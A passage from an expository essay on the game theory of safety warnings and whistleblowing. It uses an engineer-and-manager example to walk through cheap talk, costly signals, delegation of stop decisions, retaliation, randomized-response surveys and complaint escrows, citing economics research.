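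Because the messenger and the manager need similar preferences, a less cautious colleague can be a better messenger than the engineer. Suppose a colleague with a threshold of 10% has seen her evidence from Project A. He would warn the manager only if it put the danger at 74%, and the manager would believe him. The engineer would want him to stop the project at 7% too, but she does much better when he speaks for her than when the manager ignores her.

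### Warnings that cost something

The manager may believe a warning if he knows that the engineer gave something up to send it. She might spend weeks on a formal report, or stake her reputation on being right. In *Cheap Talk and Burned Money*, Austen-Smith and Banks (1998) added this possibility to Crawford and Sobel's model. "Burned money" is a loss the sender accepts that benefits no one else and serves only to make her message credible. In *A Note On Cheap Talk and Burned Money*, Kartik found an error in one of their theorems but credited them with showing that burned money can convey information even without words.

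On Project A, a stop is worth 7 − 1 = 6 to the engineer when her estimate is 7%, and 74 − 1 = 73 when it is 74%. If the downside of speaking is between 6 and 73 for her, she will speak only when her estimate is 74%. The manager knows this and stops the project when she speaks.

The engineer can be better off when warnings cost her something. On Project A, her average loss is 2.30 when a warning costs 10, compared with 5.45 when warnings are free and the manager ignores them. On Project B, where he already heeds free warnings, the same cost raises her average loss from 0.20 to 1.60 but lowers his from 0.20 to 0.10 because he no longer stops the project at 7%. A manager may therefore want to make warnings costly even when he would heed free ones, though this leaves the engineer worse off.

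The cost that makes the engineer's warnings credible also keeps her from reporting moderate dangers. On Project A, she stays silent when her estimate is 7%, and those cases include about a third of all the projects that are in fact dangerous. If the cost is above 73, she never warns, and the manager learns no more than when warnings were free.

A manager can conclude less from a warning when he does not know how much the engineer would lose by speaking. Suppose half the engineers on projects like A have secure jobs and would lose 3 by speaking, while the other half would lose 10. The secure engineers will warn whether the probability of danger is 7% or 74%. A warning then implies a 26% probability of danger, so the manager still heeds it. If more than about 83% of engineers would lose less than 6 by speaking, he would no longer stop at every warning.

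In a team, a costly warning is also a volunteer's dilemma. Suppose five engineers share an estimate of 74% and any one of them could persuade the manager. Each would gain 73 from a stop, so v = 73 in Diekmann's formula. If speaking costs 7, there is a 5% chance that nobody speaks. If it costs 40, the chance rises to 47%, although a warning at either cost would convince the manager. The best cost for such a team is the lowest that keeps its members quiet about moderate dangers.

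### Evidence that the manager can check

Costly warnings are unnecessary if the engineer can show the manager proof. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with an approach that Grossman and Milgrom began in 1981, in which people can withhold information but cannot lie about it.

If the engineer on Project A can prove her estimate, she shows it to the manager when it is 74%, and he stops. When it is 7%, she gains nothing by showing it, because he would continue anyway. The manager makes the same decisions as he would with a costly warning, and the engineer avoids the cost. But some warnings rest on experience that an engineer cannot document, and a busy manager may not have time to follow the proof.

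Silence is harder to interpret when the person with the evidence wants the project to continue. Suppose that 10% of projects are dangerous and that, as before, the test gives a warning for 80% of dangerous projects and 10% of safe ones. The contractor with the bonus will show a clean result and hide a warning. If the manager knows that the contractor ran the test, silence can only mean a warning, so he puts the probability of danger at 47% and stops the project. But if only half of contractors run the test and the manager can't tell which, silence usually means that there was no test. He then puts the probability at 15% and continues, even if the contractor has hidden a warning. A rule that everyone must run the test and record that they did so would prevent this.

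Showing checkable evidence can also take effort. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* shows that when it does, under some conditions, each sender discloses less if others disclose more. The receiver can then be worse off with additional senders. A manager with several engineers may therefore see less proof than a manager with one, because each engineer leaves the work to the others.

### Who should hold the power to stop

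The manager could give the engineer the right to stop the project instead of asking for her advice. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A superior who knows little about a matter will approve whatever a subordinate recommends if their aims are close enough. The engineer already has real authority on Project B, because the manager stops whenever she asks him to, but she has neither kind of authority on Project A.

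A manager who always heeds an engineer's warnings has in effect given her the decision, because she warns him exactly when she would have stopped the project herself. Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2014), in *Accept or Reject?*, prove this for yes-or-no decisions when the person in charge has no information of her own. Their adviser is biased toward approving a project, but the same reasoning applies to one biased toward stopping it. If the bias is too large, the person in charge ignores the advice and does better to keep the decision than to delegate it.

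| Arrangement | Manager's average loss, Project A | Engineer's, Project A | Manager's, Project B | Engineer's, Project B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager ignores warnings | 0.27 | 5.45 | 0.24 | 4.75 |
| Manager heeds all warnings, or engineer decides | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Manager sees the evidence and decides | 0.14 | 1.80 | 0.10 | 1.10 |

Garfagnini and colleagues also find that advice always works if the person in charge would, without it, choose the option the adviser favours. Suppose a project is so worrying that the manager would stop it unless he heard otherwise. An engineer who would stop at a 1% risk has no reason to call a dangerous project safe, so he can rely on her when she says it may continue, even though her warnings may be of little use to him.

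Other people's interests count besides the manager's. On Project A, he loses only 0.03 by giving the engineer the power to stop, while she gains 5.15. A planner who added up both people's losses would have a threshold of 2/105, or 1.9%, and would also stop at 7%. But if 50 office workers had the same stakes as the manager, the combined threshold would be 52/355, or about 15%, and the engineer would stop the project too often.

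Aghion and Tirole note that a right to decide can help attract someone to a job, so an employer who grants it can pay a lower wage. Other things equal, they expect organisations to let subordinates make decisions that matter a lot to them and little to their superiors. They add that contracts or the law should protect employees from having to carry out policies they find offensive, such as covering up a scandal or polluting a river.

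#### Decisions about how much

Delegation has a clearer advantage when the decision is a matter of degree. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, finds that a principal does better by delegating to a better-informed agent than by asking for advice, unless their conflict of interest is large compared with the principal's uncertainty.

In the repair example, if the manager hears nothing from the engineer, he closes the project for 12 days, and his average squared error is 5.3. Her advice lowers it to 2.3. If he lets her decide, every closure is one day longer than he wants, and his average squared error is 1. Delegating remains better for him than deciding himself as long as they disagree by no more than about 2.3 days.

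When the manager chooses how long the repairs last, he can correct for the engineer's bias, so her advice doesn't make them too long on average, but it is less detailed. If he can only stop or continue, he has no intermediate option, so if he listens to her at all, he makes the decision she prefers, which reflects her bias.

Dessein also finds that a principal who delegates usually does worse by keeping a veto, unless the conflict is extreme, and that delegating to an intermediary is sometimes best. An intermediary would not help on Project A without being able to see the evidence. A safety officer with a threshold of 10%, for example, would stop the project after every warning from the engineer, because a warning implies an 18% probability of danger. The result would be the same as if the principal decided herself.

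Advice can work even when there is much more to disagree about. In *Cheap Talk in Complex Environments*, Aybas and Callander (2024) study decisions with many possible actions and many unknowns. They find an efficient equilibrium in which the outcome is what the adviser would choose with full authority.

#### Who will look for the danger

So far the engineer has received her information without effort. Aghion and Tirole study a superior and a subordinate who each decide how hard to investigate. Suppose the engineer gains b if her preferred plan for dealing with a fault goes ahead, and βb if the manager's preferred plan does, where β is less than 1. Let E be the chance that the manager learns enough to choose for himself.

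If the manager has formal authority, her investigation gets her own plan adopted only when he has learned nothing, so she works until the marginal cost of effort equals (1 − E)b. If she has formal authority, he can't overrule her. If she learns nothing, she still gets βb whenever he is informed, so she works until the marginal cost equals (1 − βE)b. This is larger, so she investigates more when the decision is hers. For example, let b = 0.8, E = 0.5 and β = 0.25, and suppose that learning the facts with probability e costs her e²/2. She then has a 40% chance of learning the facts if the manager decides, and a 70% chance if she does. In the full model, the manager also investigates less after delegating, which leads her to investigate even more.

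Formal authority also affects what she tells the manager. She may have a lead that would make his investigation easier. If he has the final say, she shares it only when β is greater than her chance of learning the facts. In this example, β is 0.25 and her chance is 0.4, so she keeps the lead to herself, because an informed manager would probably overrule her. If she has the final say, she has every reason to share it.

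Deimen and Szalay (2017) reach the opposite conclusion about delegation when the expert chooses what to learn about. An expert with full authority gathers the information most useful to himself. If he can only advise, the decision-maker discounts advice based on such information. In some settings the expert therefore studies questions whose answers are equally useful to both, and communication then works better than delegation. An engineer with the power to stop a project may investigate harder, but she may spend that effort on the dangers that affect her most.

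Managers may also keep decisions to themselves for reasons unrelated to information. *Organizations with Power-Hungry Agents* (Dessein and Holden, 2021) models superiors who enjoy making decisions and may fail to delegate even when they are uninformed. The paper also cites experiments in which people gave up earnings to keep control.

Under a compromise that Aghion and Tirole call contingent delegation, the subordinate can act without approval, and the superior can later review the decision and reverse it at some loss. An engineer might have the right to pause the work until the manager has studied her evidence. On Project A he would lift the pause at 7% and make it permanent at 74%. If pausing is at all unpleasant for her, she won't do it at 7%, because she knows he will lift the pause. The manager then gets the decisions he wants, and the engineer can stop the work without persuading him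 first.

### Advice about when to stop

Sometimes everyone agrees that the project will have to stop, but they disagree about when. In *Timing Decisions in Organizations*, Grenadier, Malenko and Malenko (2016) show that the value of advice then depends on whether the adviser prefers to act too early or too late. Their main model is about when to invest, but they report that the main results also hold for decisions such as when to shut a plant.

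In one of their examples, restated in days, the best date for the manager is equally likely to be anywhere from day 8 to day 16. The adviser knows the date, and the manager's loss is again the square of his error.

Suppose first that the adviser is a project lead who wants to stop one day later than the manager does, so that he can finish a little more work. He says nothing until his own preferred day, then recommends a stop. The manager realises that his own best day was yesterday, but he can't go back, so he stops at once. The project lead can count on this, so he has no reason to mislead the manager. If the manager has heard nothing by day 15, he stops anyway, because his best day is then between day 14 and day 16.

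Now suppose the adviser is the cautious engineer, who wants to stop one day earlier than the manager does. If she recommends a stop on her preferred day, he learns that the best day is tomorrow, and he waits. She can foresee this, so she would speak even earlier, and he could no longer infer the date from her advice. The most she can credibly say at the start is whether the best date is before or after day 14, and he then stops on day 11 or day 15. (The paper prints the dividing lines for early and late advisers the wrong way round.)

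| Adviser and arrangement | Average square of the manager's error |
|---|---|
| No advice | 5.3 |
| Adviser prefers to stop late, manager decides | 0.8 |
| Adviser prefers to stop early, manager decides | 2.3 |
| Adviser prefers to stop early and decides | 1.0 |
| Adviser prefers to stop early and decides from day 9 onward | 0.8 |

The manager should therefore keep the decision if his adviser is reluctant to stop, and consider delegating it if she is eager to. An earlier version of the paper by Grenadier and colleagues assumes that the local manager wants to keep the plant open, and so concludes that delegating decisions such as plant closures is never best. A safety engineer whose own life is at risk has the opposite bias. If the manager delegates to such an adviser, he can limit his loss by ruling out a stop before day 9 and then leaving the date to her, as the last row of the table shows.

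A reluctant adviser becomes less useful as his bias grows. If he wanted to stop four or more days late, the manager would do better to ignore him and stop on day 12. Grenadier and colleagues find that a reluctant adviser speaks sooner if the manager might learn the truth without him, because he then gains less by waiting. Occasional outside inspections could therefore make the project lead give warnings earlier, even when the inspectors find nothing.

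In this example, stopping one day late does only a little harm. If an accident could happen on that day, the reluctant adviser's delay might far outweigh what the manager gains from his information.

### Committees with unequal thresholds

When several people share the decision, the voting rule determines whose threshold counts. Suppose the engineer would stop the project if the danger were above 1%, the safety officer if it were above 10%, and the manager if it were above 20%, and all three have seen the same evidence. If any one of them can stop the project, it stops when the danger is above 1%, so the most cautious member decides. If all three must agree to stop, it stops only above 20%, so the least cautious member decides. Under majority rule, it stops above 10%, so the safety officer decides.

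Larger committees make the two extreme rules more extreme. If members' thresholds are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0% and 20%, the lowest of three averages 5% and the highest averages 15%. In a committee of nine, the averages are 2% and 18%. The middle threshold averages 10% in both. Adding members may therefore make a committee much more cautious or much less so, depending on the rule, even if the new members' thresholds come from the same range.

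Members with different thresholds may also lie about private evidence. Suppose the five engineers who each run a test have a threshold of 1%, and they report their results to the manager, whose threshold is 20%. Two warnings imply a 7% probability of danger and three imply 74%, so he stops only if he hears of at least three.

Suppose an engineer's test is clean. If she falsely reports a warning, she changes the manager's decision only when exactly two of her colleagues have reported warnings. The probability of danger is then 7%, which is high enough for her to want to stop the project. She therefore reports a warning whatever her test shows. Her colleagues can reason the same way, so the manager cannot take the engineers' reports at face value.

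The manager may do better with less information. Suppose the engineers compare results and tell him only whether they recommend a stop. They have the same threshold, so they can be honest with each other, and they recommend a stop when there are two or more warnings. Averaged over those cases, the probability of danger is 58%, so the manager follows the recommendation. If he insisted on knowing the number of warnings, he would refuse to stop when there were only two, and the engineers would again have a reason to exaggerate.

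Committee members can also have their own evidence and different thresholds. Garfagnini and colleagues compare two arrangements for a principal and an adviser whose private evidence is equally good. In the first, the option that the adviser favours passes only if both vote for it. In the second, the principal hears the adviser's recommendation and then decides alone. The principal does better by deciding alone. If an engineer and a manager must both vote for a stop, the engineer's vote matters only when the manager has also seen something worrying, so she is willing to vote for a stop on weak evidence.

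## When speaking up is punished or ignored

When an engineer raises a concern, the head of the project decides whether to act on it, and the engineer's own manager may decide whether and how she is punished for raising it.

Let B be what she gains if her concern changes the outcome, and r the chance that it does. Let t be the chance that someone retaliates and L her loss if they do. Speaking also has some cost, k, that nobody imposes on purpose, such as the evenings she spends writing the report. She speaks if

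r × B > t × L + k.

Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance of danger. She would lose 100 if a dangerous project continued and 10 if the project stopped, so a stop is worth 50 − 10 = 40 to her. She would lose 100 from retaliation and 2 from writing the report.

| Chance of retaliation | Expected loss from speaking | She speaks only if her chance of changing the outcome is above |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 32 | 80% |
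| 10% | 12 | 30% |
| 3% | 5 | 12.5% |
| 0% | 2 | 5% |

Protecting engineers from retaliation is not enough to make them speak up if they expect to be ignored. An engineer who believes that only one concern in ten changes anything will stay silent even if her company cuts the chance of retaliation from 30% to 3%. If she believes it is one in twenty-five, she will stay silent even with no chance of retaliation. But an engineer who is 90% sure that the head of the project will act on her concern will speak up despite a 30% chance of retaliation.

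The head of the project may have sensible reasons for ignoring concerns. *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure* (2026) models whistleblowing in Britain's National Health Service. In the model, investigating every report is not worthwhile. Whoever receives a report therefore looks at how many colleagues support it, because true reports tend to attract more support than malicious ones. This support matters only for moderately severe problems, since outsiders can verify a catastrophe themselves and nobody investigates trivial problems.

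For example, suppose that 20% of reports are true and the rest are malicious, that investigating a report costs 30, and that confirming a true one is worth 100. An investigation is worth only 20 on average, less than it costs, so the head of the project dismisses the report. If a colleague would support 80% of true reports and 20% of malicious ones, a supported report has a 50% chance of being true, and he investigates it. But if colleagues are afraid to support anyone, he dismisses every report. Colleagues who expect this have no reason to risk supporting one, so he never gets the evidence that would persuade him to investigate.

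### Why a manager may not want to know

Some managers discourage bad news without meaning to. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) studies firms that judge work by a supervisor's opinion because they can't measure it objectively. Workers then have a reason to tell the supervisor what he already believes.

Suppose a manager wants an engineer to test a project carefully but cannot see whether she does. The project is equally likely to be dangerous or safe. Her test is right 80% of the time, and the manager has a private impression that is right 70% of the time. He pays her a bonus if her report matches his impression. If she doesn't know his impression, her report will match it 62% of the time if she tests and reports honestly, but only 50% of the time if she guesses. The bonus therefore encourages both effort and honesty.

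Now suppose she overhears a remark that correctly reveals the manager's impression 90% of the time. The remark suggests that he thinks the project is safe, but her test indicates danger. There is only a 15% chance that he also has an impression of danger, so she reports that the project is safe. She could even skip the test, repeat what he seems to think, and earn the bonus 90% of the time. The manager hears his own opinion and may mistake it for independent confirmation.

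Prendergast shows that a firm may do best to give up incentive pay to keep its workers honest, although they then have less reason to work hard. He also expects firms to centralise more decisions because of the pressure to conform. Ewerhart and Schmitz reply in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* that a well-designed contract can secure both effort and honesty.

In the example, the manager could pay nine times the usual bonus for a report that contradicts his remark but agrees with his impression. The engineer would then do best to report her test result honestly, and running the test would raise her average pay from 0.90 to 1.12 times the usual bonus. But to pay the larger bonus, the manager would have to admit that his remark had been misleading, and he could save the money by denying it.

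A manager may also prefer not to act on bad news even when he believes it. *Is no news bad news?* (Levitt and Snyder, 1997) studies a project whose success depends on an agent's early effort. The agent later receives a private signal about how the project is going. Levitt and Snyder find that the manager can get this information free only if he doesn't use it in a way that affects the outcome.

Suppose a project lead can work hard at a cost of 10, which the manager cannot observe. He can pay her a bonus for success but cannot fine her for failure. Partway through, she sees a sign that is either good or bad:

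| Project lead | Chance of a good sign | Success after a good sign | Success after a bad sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works hard | 80% | 90% | 20% |
| Does not | 40% | 90% | 5% |

If the project always continues, it succeeds 76% of the time when the employee works hard and 39% when she doesn't. A bonus of 27 for success is enough to make her work hard, because doing so raises her chance of earning it by 37 percentage points, which is worth 10. She has no reason to hide a bad sign, since the manager will not act on it.

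If he cancels the project after bad news, she loses a 20% chance of the bonus by telling him, so he must pay her at least a fifth of the bonus for the news. But a lead who has done little work collects this payment more often, because she sees a bad sign 60% of the time instead of 20%. To keep the lead working hard, he has to raise the bonus to about 36 and pay about 7 for bad news. Her average pay rises from 20.5 to 27.1.

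Since a hard-working lead sees a bad sign one time in five, each cancellation adds about 33 to what the manager pays her. He would do better to promise in advance that he will continue a failing project unless it would lose him more than 33. Levitt and Snyder find that a principal who can make a binding promise will continue some projects that he expects to lose money. This is efficient for the manager if only his money is at stake, but if a failed project would injure the neighbours, the promise protects his incentive scheme by putting them at risk.

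People sometimes refuse to believe a warning that would help them, so pay does not explain every case. *Groupthink* (Bénabou, 2013) models people whose hopes and fears about the future affect how they feel now, and who can choose how to interpret bad news. In the model, one person's denial makes others more likely to deny the bad news if it harms them, and less likely if it benefits them.

Suppose a warning means that two engineers will each suffer a harm of 20 whatever they do. An engineer who accepts the warning can take a precaution that spares her a further 20, but she will dread the remaining harm until it arrives, and the dread is half as bad as the harm she expects. If her colleague is realistic, she suffers 10 in dread and avoids 20 of harm by taking the precaution, so she accepts the warning. But if her colleague is in denial, his carelessness will do her another 40 of harm. If she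 accepted the warning, she would expect a harm of 60 and suffer 30 in dread, which outweighs the 20 she would avoid. She therefore prefers denial too, and her own carelessness gives him the same reason to stay in denial.

If his denial helped her instead, perhaps because optimism made him work harder on their shared project, she would have less to dread and find the warning easier to face. A manager's denial usually does more harm to the engineers than theirs does to him, so his denial is more likely to spread to them than theirs is to him.

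### Hiding who spoke

When a manager does want to retaliate, promising the reporter confidentiality may not be enough. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2019), in *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, analyse a game with three players, such as a head office, a site manager hiding a fault, and an engineer who knows about it. Head office cannot verify what the engineer says, but it can send an inspector.

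Suppose head office sends an inspector whenever the engineer reports the fault and never otherwise. It keeps her report secret, but when the inspector arrives, the manager knows she made one. He can threaten in advance to punish her if there is an inspection. If the punishment is worse for her than the fault, she says nothing, and no inspector comes. The manager loses nothing by making the threat because he never has to carry it out.

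Now suppose head office also inspects some sites where nobody has reported anything. An inspection no longer proves that the engineer spoke. If the manager punishes her only when he is sure that she did, she is safe. If he punishes her after every inspection, he will sometimes punish an engineer who kept quiet, and he may then lose a skilled employee or face a claim for unfair dismissal.

Let D be the manager's loss from an inspection, and R his cost of carrying out the mildest punishment that would silence her. Head office inspects with probability i₁ after a report and i₀ after silence. If he threatens her, she stays silent and his average loss is i₀ × (D + R). If he does not, she reports him and his average loss is i₁ × D. The threat is worthwhile only if

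i₀/i₁ < D/(D + R).

If an inspection and a punishment would each cost him 60, head office can stop him from making the threat by inspecting silent sites more than half as often as sites with a report. For example, it could inspect 60% of sites with a report and just over 30% of silent sites. If a law against retaliation raised his cost of punishing the engineer to 180, head office would need to inspect silent sites only just over a quarter as often as sites with a report, so it would need fewer inspections to hide whether she had reported.

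Head office also has to keep the two inspection rates different. If it inspected every site equally often, the engineer's report would change nothing, so she would have no reason to make one. Chassang and Padró i Miquel conclude that a successful policy must respond to reports, but not fully, because employees may report nothing if head office promises to act on every concern.

Head office also cannot judge the policy by counting reports, because a site with no reports may be safe, or people there may be afraid to report. Chassang and Padró i Miquel show that head office can still learn from unverifiable reports if it accounts for how the policy affects what people say. For instance, it could inspect more of the silent sites in one randomly chosen region. If reports then rise there, some of the earlier silence was probably due to fear.

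### Deniable answers in a garment factory

The same idea works for surveys. In randomised response, a method from 1965, each person rolls a die in private. Anyone who rolls a 1 or a 2 must answer "yes", and everyone else must answer truthfully. A "yes" therefore doesn't prove that the person has anything to report. But someone who has nothing to report and fears the boss may answer "no" whatever the die shows. If enough people do this, most "yes" answers come from people with a real complaint, who soon become afraid to answer "yes" too.

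Chassang and Zehnder (2024), in *Secure Survey Design in Organizations*, show that in theory this method is no better than asking directly. They propose "hard garbling", where the survey system switches some "no" answers to "yes", so nobody can opt out. This outperformed direct questions in their laboratory experiments. In an earlier version of the paper, they reported that people did not always behave as the theory predicts at first, but came to do so when they could learn from other players' results.

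In *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (2023), Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues tested hard garbling at two plants of a large clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh. Interviewers phoned 2,245 workers outside working hours and asked whether their supervisor had threatened, physically harassed or sexually harassed them in the past year. About four-fifths of the workers were women, and more than 90% of the managers were men. For a randomly chosen half of the workers, the system recorded a fifth of "no" answers as "yes", and the interviewer told them this beforehand. The analysis covers 2,143 workers; most of the others were excluded because one interviewer had not followed the procedure.

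| Type of harassment | Workers reporting it when asked directly | Effect of switching answers | Estimated share of workers reporting it with switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 9.9% | +45% | 13.5% |
| Physical | 1.5% | +290% | 5.7% |
| Sexual | 1.8% | +271% | 7.7% |

The increases for physical and sexual harassment look enormous because so few workers had reported either when asked directly. In absolute terms, all three effects are between 4 and 5 percentage points. They exclude the switched answers, which Boudreau and colleagues could subtract because they knew how many there were. If a fifth of "no" answers become "yes", the share of workers who really said "yes" is

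(recorded share − 0.2) / 0.8.

About 24.6% of workers were recorded as reporting physical harassment, which means that 5.7% reported it themselves. A supervisor who saw one leaked "yes" could infer only a 23% chance that the worker had complained. Switching some answers from "no" to "yes" also gives workers less to gain by saying "no", because the system will record a complaint one time in five anyway.

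Boudreau and colleagues also tried two simpler ways of making people feel safe. In some interviews, the interviewer first chatted about family and hobbies to build trust. In others, the interviewer did not ask the worker to name their team or supervisor. Neither change increased reporting significantly.

The interviewers told workers in the switching group that the system made it safe to report. Boudreau and colleagues acknowledge that some workers may have responded to this reassurance without understanding how the system worked. They assume that no worker invented a complaint, which is plausible where complaining carries a stigma but less so where it brings an advantage. A registered follow-up, *Hard garbling methods for monitoring harassment at scale*, compares higher and lower rates of switching in several factories.

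A survey that randomly switches some answers would be a poor way to decide whether to stop a project. If five engineers all think a project is safe and the survey switches each answer with a 20% chance, it will record at least one warning 67% of the time. But a company could use such a survey to estimate how many of its engineers have worries they are not raising, and then decide where to look.

### When one report is enough and when it is not

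If one report is enough to stop a project, retaliation makes free riding worse. In Diekmann's game with five engineers and a benefit of 100, the chance that nobody speaks up is 13% when speaking up lowers an engineer's payoff by 20. If retaliation raises that loss to 60, the chance rises to 53%.

*Whistleblowing and diffusion of responsibility* (Choo, Grimm and colleagues, 2019) tested whether people leave reporting to others. In the game, one player proposes how to divide a pot of money, and the others can reject the offer. Only the proposer and some of the other players, the insiders, know how large the pot is. A small offer may be fair if the pot is small, but outsiders may reject it because they don't know the pot's size. Insiders therefore gain money by revealing that the pot is small. If the pot is large, an insider who reveals it can only be acting out of concern for others.

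In an earlier version of the study, Grimm, Choo and colleagues (2016) report that insiders who stood to gain money did not leave reporting to one another, even though each would have gained more if another insider had reported. Insiders with only altruistic reasons were much less likely to speak up when someone else could. Grimm, Choo and colleagues conclude that policymakers should make sure potential whistleblowers see a gain for their own group, and need not worry about free riding among them.

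This is encouraging for engineers who would be hurt by a fault, but less so for those who could only protect customers or neighbours, because the altruistic insiders held back much as the bystanders in Copenhagen did. The conclusion about free riding may not hold when the reporter risks her career, since the insiders who gained money had little to fear from speaking.

#### The fear of being the only one

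When a single report is easy to dismiss, an engineer wants her colleagues to speak up too, because she may suffer retaliation and achieve nothing if she reports alone.

Suppose two engineers know of a fault. If both report it, each gains g, which is larger for more serious faults. If only one reports it, she loses 30 and nothing changes. An engineer who thinks her colleague will report the fault with probability q reports it too if g × q is greater than 30 × (1 − q). For a fault with g = 20, she has to be more than 60% sure that he will report it.

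If the engineers trusted each other completely, they could report every fault with g above zero. But each has a slightly different impression of how serious a fault is, and neither can see the other's. Suppose each reports only faults that seem serious enough, and one engineer thinks a fault only just qualifies. Her colleague's impression is about as likely to be below the threshold as above it, so there is a 50% chance that he will report. She is then indifferent between reporting and staying silent only if g = 30. The engineers therefore stay silent about faults with g between 0 and 30, although both would gain if they both reported. If a lone reporter lost 10 instead of 30 to retaliation, they would report any fault with g above 10.

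*Reporting Sexual Misconduct in the #MeToo Era* (Cheng and Hsiaw, 2022) uses this kind of uncertainty to explain why people underreport harassment. Several reports reveal a pattern of behaviour and make retaliation less likely, so each victim's decision depends on what she expects the others to do. In the model, people underreport if and only if the misconduct is widespread. A manager with many victims may therefore be safer than the number of potential witnesses suggests, because each victim is waiting for another to report.

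#### Complaints held in escrow

*Information Escrows* (Ayres and Unkovic, 2012) proposes a way to remove the disadvantage of being the first to complain. A victim of harassment gives her complaint to a trusted intermediary, who passes it to the authorities only if someone else complains about the same person. In the example of the two engineers, an engineer who complains alone no longer loses 30, because the intermediary doesn't pass her complaint on. Each engineer gains g if the other also complains, so both can deposit their complaints without having to trust each other.

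An escrow could also reduce false alarms. In the earlier example, five engineers each run a test that gives a warning for 80% of dangerous projects and 10% of safe ones. If each engineer deposits any warning she sees and the escrow releases the warnings once it has two, it will release them for over 99% of dangerous projects and 8% of safe ones. But if only two of the engineers have run a test, it will release nothing for 36% of dangerous projects. In many of these cases, the escrow would be holding a warning while the danger grew.

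Evidence from Bangladesh suggests that many harassment victims who filed a complaint in an escrow would wait for a second complaint that never came. Boudreau and colleagues estimate that when a team had at least one victim of sexual harassment, the chance that it had a second was only 8%, compared with 14% for physical harassment and 17% for threats. They infer that an escrow would do little for victims who are alone, and that a rule requiring several complaints would miss most cases. However, the survey covered an average of about seven workers per team, and teams averaged about 53. Many victims who seemed to be alone may therefore have had fellow victims who were not surveyed.

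An escrow can also hide a complaint that someone would have made openly. An engineer willing to report alone may instead deposit her complaint because that is safer, and if nobody matches it, the head of the project never hears of the fault. Cheng and Hsiaw find that escrows, which they call confidential holding tanks, can encourage reporting, but that such remedies are sometimes ineffective or counterproductive. Greater awareness of misconduct may also lead managers to avoid mentoring subordinates, which in turn affects reporting.

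#### Whether two accusers are more credible than one

*Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2019) shows that two complaints may not be much stronger evidence than one when the accused person chooses how many people to wrong. Escrows and rules that require corroboration depend on the assumption that a second complaint makes the evidence much stronger.

Suppose a manager could hide a fault in either of two engineers' work, and faces severe punishment if the company concludes that he hid at least one. A second hidden fault would give him a second potential accuser, so he hides at most one. An engineer who discovers a hidden fault can then infer that her colleague has found nothing. She expects no support, and if she alone accuses the manager, she will probably suffer retaliation.

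An engineer who has found no fault can expect more support for a false accusation than an honest engineer can for a true one. If she wants the manager gone, she can hope that her colleague has found a real fault and will accuse him too. Suppose an engineer who has found a fault reports it 40% of the time, and one who has found nothing invents a fault 5% of the time. An honest accuser who believes her colleague has found nothing expects support with a probability of only 5%. A false accuser who thinks there is an even chance that her colleague has found a fault expects support with a probability of 22.5%. Honest engineers therefore become less willing to speak and dishonest ones more willing, until a report is hardly evidence of a fault and the manager risks little by hiding one.

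Pei and Strulovici (2020), in *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility*, find that reducing the punishment can help. A manager who faces a milder penalty has less reason to stop at one offence, so an honest witness no longer has to assume that she is alone. They compare several ways of handling multiple accusations and find that the problem arises when a court combines them to decide whether the defendant committed at least one unspecified offence. They also consider publishing two people's accusations only if both accuse the same person, much as an escrow would, and conclude that this can never produce both highly informative reports and few offences. An escrow protects dishonest accusers as well as honest ones, and it does not give an honest witness a colleague who has seen the same thing.

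When witnesses tend to see the same evidence, however, Pei and Strulovici find that fear of retaliation makes reports more informative. If a machine has one fault that any engineer's test can detect, an engineer who has seen a real warning believes there is about an 80% chance that any given colleague has seen one too. Suppose she has one colleague, who reports every warning he sees, and a lone accuser loses 30. Her expected loss from reporting is then 6. If she instead invents a warning about a machine she knows to be safe, she has only a 10% chance of support, and her expected loss is 27. Retaliation thus discourages liars more than honest witnesses, which makes a report more credible, as with other warnings that expose the sender to a loss.

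A company needs to know where a danger comes from before it decides how much corroboration to require. If two engineers independently find the same crack in a machine, their reports are convincing. But a manager who is hiding problems can arrange for each engineer to see a different one, so a rule that requires two witnesses to the same problem may protect him.

### More protection and more reports

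Protecting whistleblowers reduces their expected punishment, but it may also change how seriously others take their reports. *Whistleblower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2020) studies this in a laboratory experiment modelled on corporate fraud. Protection led to more reports of misbehaviour, as predicted. The theory also predicted that more offenders would be caught and fewer people would misbehave, but neither happened.

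False reports are one likely reason. Critics of whistleblower laws worry that employees who do poor work will invent complaints to protect their jobs. Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2017), an earlier version of the study, distinguishes "belief-based" protection, which is easy to obtain, from a stricter "fact-based" kind. Belief-based protection increased both true and false reports. The false ones gave prosecutors less reason to investigate, which weakened deterrence. Fact-based protection reduced these problems.

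For example, suppose that 30 of a company's 100 projects have a hidden fault. Without protection, engineers report 6 of the faults and make 1 false report, so 86% of reports are true. With protection, they report 18 of the faults but also make 22 false reports, so only 45% are true. If an investigation is worthwhile only when a report is more likely true than false, the company investigates every report when engineers are unprotected and none when they are protected. With protection, the company therefore finds none of the faults, even though engineers report three times as many of them.

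In the 2020 version, Mechtenberg and colleagues attribute less of the failure to improve detection and deterrence to false reports. They conclude that neither unfounded claims nor less informative reports fully explain it. Filtering out false reports might therefore not have been enough to produce the gains their theory predicted.

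## Rules that assign, share or pay for the task

An organisation can give one engineer the job of calling a halt, ask who is willing and choose among the volunteers, or pay whoever does it, rather than leave its engineers to guess who will act. To compare these rules, suppose again that everyone knows the fault is real, that one halt is enough, and that each engineer's private cost is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

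### Naming one person

If a halt is worth 1 to each of five engineers and they decide independently, each acts only when her cost is below 0.28. There is a 20% chance that nobody acts, and their total payoff averages 3.81. If the company instead names one engineer, and everyone knows the others will leave the decision to her, she always acts because her cost is never above 1. Her cost averages 0.5, so the average total rises to 5 − 0.5 = 4.5. A planner who could see all the costs would choose the engineer with the lowest cost, which averages 1/6, and raise the average total to 4.83. Naming one engineer therefore achieves about two-thirds of the possible gain, and the company doesn't need to know anyone's cost.

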